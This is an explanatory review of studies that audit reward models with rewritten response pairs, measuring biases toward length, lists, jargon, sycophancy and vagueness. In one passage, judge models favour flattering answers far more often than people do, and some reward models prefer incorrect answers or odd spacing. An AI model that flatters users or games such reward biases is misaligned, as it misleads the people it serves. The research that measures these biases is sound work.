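The result on the last version of the dataset is the most impressive because that version contains no short positive reviews. A method based on matching would have nothing to match a long positive review with, but GPT-4o can write a short one. The result also somewhat supports the first assumption, because RATE would have reported an effect if GPT-4o had made reviews more positive whenever it made them longer. However, the test covers only this one off-target change.

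In both tests, the true effect is zero or close to it, so a rewriter that returned every text unchanged would get a perfect result. GPT-4o seems to have returned a text unchanged at least once. One helpfulness example, about Jesus and a woman at a well, has the same reward to five decimal places in all three versions.

In a third test, Reber and colleagues estimated the effect on ArmoRM of helpfulness, an attribute that should matter. They used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, and increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The simple comparison's estimate grew with the correlation, while both rewrite-based estimates remained nearly constant. Of those two, the double-rewrite estimate varied less.

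The true effect of helpfulness is unknown, though, and a method that always reported half of it would be just as steady. Together, the three tests show that RATE resists misleading correlations in the data, but not that it measures a sizeable effect accurately.

It would be easy to test RATE on a known effect. Wang and colleagues added a fixed bonus to a reward model's scores whenever a response contained a list, to see whether their search would suggest lists as a possible bias. Running RATE before and after adding such a bonus of 0.5 would show whether its estimate for lists rises by 0.5. The estimate for length should stay the same. If it also rose, GPT-4o must be adding lists when it lengthens a response.

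### What RATE found in three reward models

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to three open reward models that ranked near the top of the popular RewardBench benchmark. Their most interesting findings concern length, because developers have long worried that reward models give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality.

The first model, FsfairX, has a reputation for length bias. Reber and colleagues estimated a smaller effect of length with RATE than with the simple comparison, and they suggest that earlier evaluations may have exaggerated the bias because longer answers also differ in other ways. The company NCSOFT built the second model, OffsetBias, to correct several biases in FsfairX. According to the RATE estimates, OffsetBias removed the remaining length bias but began to penalize complexity. The third model, ArmoRM, reduced the length bias without penalizing complexity.

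The lower estimate for FsfairX could come from removing a misleading correlation or from second rewrites that don't fully restore the original length. The comparison between FsfairX and OffsetBias is more reliable, because incomplete rewrites should shrink the estimates for both models.

The style of the rewrites might explain the complexity penalty. Incomplete rewrites can't, because they shrink an effect without reversing it. When asked to make the one-word response "Drama" more complex, GPT-4o began with "Drama, in its myriad forms and multifaceted expressions". In a response about a football team's donation to a children's charity, it changed "made a gift" to "bestowed a philanthropic gift". OffsetBias may be penalizing pompous wording rather than complex ideas.

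RATE's main advantage is its low cost. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. At the 25 cents per edit that CEBaB's workers earned, having people edit each review once would have cost $6,250.

### Reward models on human-edited pairs

The most direct check would be to run a reward model on human edits and on model rewrites of the same texts, as Gat and colleagues did with star-rating classifiers. A search of the literature found no study that does this with CEBaB or with the film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had workers revise, though both datasets are public. CEBaB would be especially suitable because some of its pairs are two edited versions of the same review, so any tidying that workers do regardless of the goal would affect both texts, as with RATE.

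*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) applied reward models to other human edits, in which professional writers improved passages written by a language model. Skywork-8B, a general-purpose reward model, matched the expert preferences in only 54.2% of the pairs, barely better than guessing. These edits can't provide a reference effect for a single attribute, though, because the writers fixed clichés, wordiness and anything else that bothered them.

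The closest comparison between human and automatic edits is in *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025), which tested whether 17 reward models prefer White Mainstream English to African American Language. One set of pairs was made by translating RewardBench texts from mainstream English into African American Language with fixed rules, such as dropping "is". The other set contains 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets in African American Language that people had translated into mainstream English.

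On the rule-based pairs, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On the human-translated pairs, the effects ranged from −0.65 to 0.34, and 11 of the 17 models scored African American Language higher. For FsfairX, the effect in favor of mainstream English fell from 0.71 on the rule-based pairs to 0.05 on the human-translated pairs.

The gap does not reliably measure how much the rules exaggerate the bias, because the two sets contain different texts. The tweets also had no prompts, so the reward models scored them as responses to an empty message. Mire and colleagues think that these differences explain part of the gap.

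The direction of translation also differs, since the original text is in mainstream English in the rule-based pairs but usually in African American Language in the human-translated ones. If translation makes a text less natural and reward models give less natural text lower scores, they will score the original higher in both sets, which is roughly what happened. Speakers of the dialect who rated some of the rule-based translations gave them only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Both sets compare an unedited original with a version edited once, so neither can separate the effect of dialect on a reward model's score from the effect of editing.

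## Checking reward-model rewrites with human and model judges

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on attributes whose effects they could assume, and did not have anyone rate the rewrites. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the same double rewriting, then asked people which response in each pair they preferred. Their preferences don't show whether the two responses differ only in the intended attribute.

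### Five attributes, 100 questions each

The study covers length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). For the first three, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 real questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used 100 questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw.

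GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the attribute, and then rewrote the result to remove it. The version with the attribute is *x⁺* and the version without it is *x⁻*. Three people read each pair, chose the better response or declared a tie, and briefly explained their choice. Online workers judged four of the attributes. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because the questions required expertise, though they also knew the study's purpose.

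Two measures compare these votes with a reward model's scores:

> Skew = share of pairs in which f(x⁺) > f(x⁻)
>
> Miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority prefer different responses

People also have a skew, which is how often the majority prefers *x⁺*. Suppose a model prefers the version with more jargon in five pairs out of ten, and people prefer it in two. If those two are among the model's five, the miscalibration is 30%. If neither is, it is 70%. Different skews therefore guarantee some miscalibration, but it can also occur when the skews are equal.

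### Where reward models and people disagree

The four reward models have 2 to 27 billion parameters, and their developers trained them all on the same preference dataset from the company Skywork. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

| | Reward models prefer the version with the attribute | People prefer it | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 12.6% |
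| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | below 44% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 40.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | above 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | above 50% |

(The limit for length follows from the average and the other four figures.)

The reward models' skew toward structure was the largest of the five, but people liked structured answers just as much, so without the human votes structure would have looked like the worst bias. The reward models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, so they don't favor it as such, but people chose it far less often. The models' choices also seem to be a poor guide to when people welcome jargon. If the two sets of choices were unrelated, their skews would imply disagreement in about 49% of pairs, and the actual rate is higher.

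Bharadwaj and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the responses directly. These models chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

The correlations show the same pattern. For each pair, the researchers measured how much more of an attribute, such as length, one response had than the other, and correlated this with which response won. The average correlation over the five attributes was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The average for people includes a positive correlation for structure, so it understates how much they disliked some of the other attributes.

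One likely source is the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

The result for length is already somewhat dated. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a short correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a rewrite of the correct answer that was almost three times as long. A model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long. An older model favoured the long version, but several newer ones penalized it, sometimes so much that they preferred the incorrect answer. This design needs no human vote because the right answer is known, although a rewriter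 could still introduce a mistake while padding the solution.

### How firm the human majorities are

Miscalibration treats the majority vote as correct, and for some attributes that vote is shaky. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, leaving out ties and three-way splits. If *A* is that rate, then

> share of unanimous votes = 3A − 2

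This gives 57% for vagueness, 42% for structure, 32% for jargon, 22% for sycophancy and 16% for length. Three people who each chose at random between two responses would all agree 25% of the time.

Overall, about two thirds of the majorities on length still preferred the shorter version, but the votes are weak evidence about any particular pair. If each judge had a 40% chance of preferring the longer version, whatever the pair, the majority would prefer it in 35% of pairs, close to the actual 33.7%. A model that always preferred the shorter version would then match the judges' underlying preference perfectly and still have a miscalibration of 35%. Much of the measured disagreement on length could therefore be noise in the votes, which more judges per pair would reduce.

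### A preferred response is not a valid counterfactual

The votes show whether people would endorse the reward model's choice, which matters to a developer because a reward model is supposed to stand in for human preference. But the judges, like the reward model, compared two whole responses, so their votes don't show that the attribute caused the choice.

Bharadwaj and colleagues print one of the vagueness pairs, and its two answers differ in structure as well as vagueness. The specific answer is in continuous prose, while the vague one is broken into labelled items such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges". Reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of the structure pairs, so the labels may well have helped the vague answer win.

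Suppose, for illustration, that vagueness lowers the reward by 0.2 and the labelled items raise it by 0.5. The reward model then scores the vague answer 0.3 higher, and the audit records a preference for vagueness even though vagueness lowers the reward. If the judges mark the answer down for the missing detail and ignore the layout, the pair also counts as miscalibration on vagueness, although the disagreement between the judges and the reward model is about layout.

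An off-target change can also hide a disagreement between people and the reward model. If a longer rewrite happens to explain a point more clearly, people may prefer it and the model may score it higher, even if the model would also have rewarded pure padding and people wouldn't. Human edits and rewrites on CEBaB have the same problem of correlated errors.

Double rewriting can't remove such changes, because it cancels only those that GPT-4o makes in both directions. The prompts for vagueness practically require a difference in content, since GPT-4o is told to touch on a wider range of aspects in one and to go deeper into the most relevant aspect in the other. Length has a similar problem in the paper's illustration, where a short sentence about exercise becomes a long one that also mentions "cardiovascular system functionality" and "cortisol levels". People disliked jargon, so technical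 terms like these may explain some of their dislike of longer answers.

(The printed prompt for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing sycophancy. This is probably a misprint, since people would hardly have preferred the structured version nearly nine times in ten if both versions had the same layout.)

The appendix gives the judges' instructions, their agreement and all the prompts, but no rating of the rewrites. For CEBaB, by contrast, people labelled all four concepts in every text, so the benchmark could exclude pairs in which a second concept had changed. A similar check would take little work here, because Bharadwaj and colleagues already had automatic labels for length, lists, jargon and vagueness and could apply all of them to every pair. They could also use the judges' written explanations to see how often something other than the intended attribute decided a vote.

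### Retraining on rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with more rewrites. For each attribute, they selected training pairs in which neither response had it, and had GPT-4o add it to the response that annotators had rejected. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per attribute, which trains the models to prefer the response without the attribute. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary examples.

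Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

| | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
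| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Only jargon and vagueness show a clear improvement. The increases for structure and sycophancy are within the margin of error, but they make sense because the new pairs always penalize the attribute, even though people liked structured answers and the reward models already rewarded flattery slightly less than people did.

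It is less clear what the models learned about vagueness. The training pairs use single rewrites, so only the losing response carries GPT-4o's editing habits. The prompts that add the attribute also produced the test pairs. If GPT-4o tends to add labelled items when it makes an answer vague, the retrained model could learn to penalize those items and improve on the test without becoming better at recognizing vagueness. Vague answers written by people would make a fairer test.

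### Rewrites as feedback for an explainer

A search for other reward-model audits from 2026 found none that had people rate the rewrites. Researchers have used language models as judges instead, most directly in *RewardExplainer*.

He and colleagues train a language model to explain a reward model's scores. This explainer reads a prompt and two responses, and proposes behaviours that might account for the difference in reward, such as "Restates the original equation before solving it." Another model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal succeeds if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. Further training makes the explainer more likely to produce successful proposals.

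Testing both the addition and the removal of a behaviour gives some protection against the effects of general clean-up by the rewriter. Clean-up shifts the reward in the same direction in both cases, so it can't by itself make a behaviour with no effect pass the test. Such a behaviour can still pass if the rewriter improves the text when adding it and damages the text when removing it.

Two of the published examples contain other changes of this kind. In one, the behaviour is naming the source of the information. The rewriter turned "FM system" into "According to the statement, FM systems." and the reward rose by 1.2, but the edit also corrected the singular to a plural and added a full stop. In the other, the behaviour is asking the user which type of wave they mean. The rewriter replaced an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon with this one, and the reward rose by 2.5. Removing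 only a similar invitation from the better response lowered the reward by just 0.3, so removing the moon question may have helped more than adding the new one.

An explainer trained on such feedback can learn to propose behaviours whose rewrites have rewarded side effects. For FsfairX, one of the reward models that Reber and colleagues audited, training the smallest explainer raised the share of proposals that succeeded in both directions from 32% to 48%, but some of this gain could come from side effects. A second test avoids this problem because it uses no rewrites. A judge model sees only the proposal and the two original responses, and guesses which response scored higher. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 92%, which is better evidence that the explanations improved.

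### Scores from model judges

He and colleagues checked their rewrites on 50 response pairs. GPT-5-mini wrote the rewrites, and GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored them from 1 to 10. To score high, a rewrite had to add or remove the behaviour and leave the rest of the response unchanged.

The check compares three ways of rewriting. A random perturbation is an edit to the response made without information about the behaviour. A direct rewrite follows a plain instruction to add or remove the behaviour. For an evidence-guided rewrite, a model first finds the phrases that show the behaviour, and the rewriter concentrates on those.

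| | Adding: GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Removing: GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.17 | 3.33 | 1.82 | 4.21 |
| Direct | 9.38 | 9.44 | 7.97 | 8.43 |
| Evidence-guided | 9.60 | 9.49 | 9.32 | 9.19 |

Using evidence to guide the rewrites makes little difference when adding a behaviour but clearly helps when removing one. Part of the improvement may come from selection, because the evidence-guided procedure also discards behaviours that don't clearly separate the two responses. The random edits are a very weak baseline, since they could produce the intended change only by luck.

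GPT-5-mini doesn't seem to favour its own work, as it scored the direct rewrites slightly lower than GPT-4.1-mini did. But both judges come from OpenAI and may overlook the same things. They also differed by 2.4 points on random removals, so scores on this scale don't have a very firm meaning. No person scored any of the 50 pairs, although *Truth or Twist?* had found that model judges differed widely from people on the simpler question of whether a label had flipped.

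Wang and colleagues, who searched for unknown biases in Skywork-V2-8B, also used model judges and ran a wider set of checks. For 16 of their 17 attributes, GPT-5-mini found the intended attribute in 92% to 99.9% of the rewrites. The figure was 77% for the remaining attribute, which was long, wordy bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos.

Their formula calls for two rewrites of each response, but for these attributes they saved money by using the original as the version without the attribute. This brings back the weakness of single rewrites. Some originals also already had the attribute. For the wordy bullet points, 30% did, so the share with the attribute differed by only 48 percentage points between originals and rewrites, and the comparison would recover about half of the true effect. This weak contrast may be one reason the reward model showed no statistically significant preference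 for the attribute.

GPT-5-mini, which was also one of the three rewriters, gave the vast majority of the pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only the target. In a blind test, a model shown the original and the rewrite usually guessed correctly which attribute was meant to change. This test can reveal conspicuous off-target changes, because the model would have guessed those instead, but it can't detect small ones.

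For the same response and attribute, the reward differences from any two rewriters had a correlation of only 0.51 to 0.53, over 4,320 cases. If each difference is the sum of a part that all the rewriters share and a part specific to one rewriter, and the specific parts are equally variable across rewriters, about half of the variation comes from the choice of rewriter. The shared half isn't necessarily all due to the intended attribute, because rewriters can have habits in common.

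Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) try to separate out such habits in *BiasReducer*, a method for editing reward models. They train one part of their system to capture changes that recur across all their rewrites, so that the parts representing length or confidence don't absorb them. This should help with general clean-up, but not with a change that comes with only one attribute, like the labelled items in the vague answer.

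Judges can rate the rewrites highly even though the rewriters agree only modestly with each other, because a judge and a reward model can differ in which changes they treat as minor. For example, one bias Wang and colleagues found is that Skywork-V2-8B often scores a response higher when its words are separated by three spaces.
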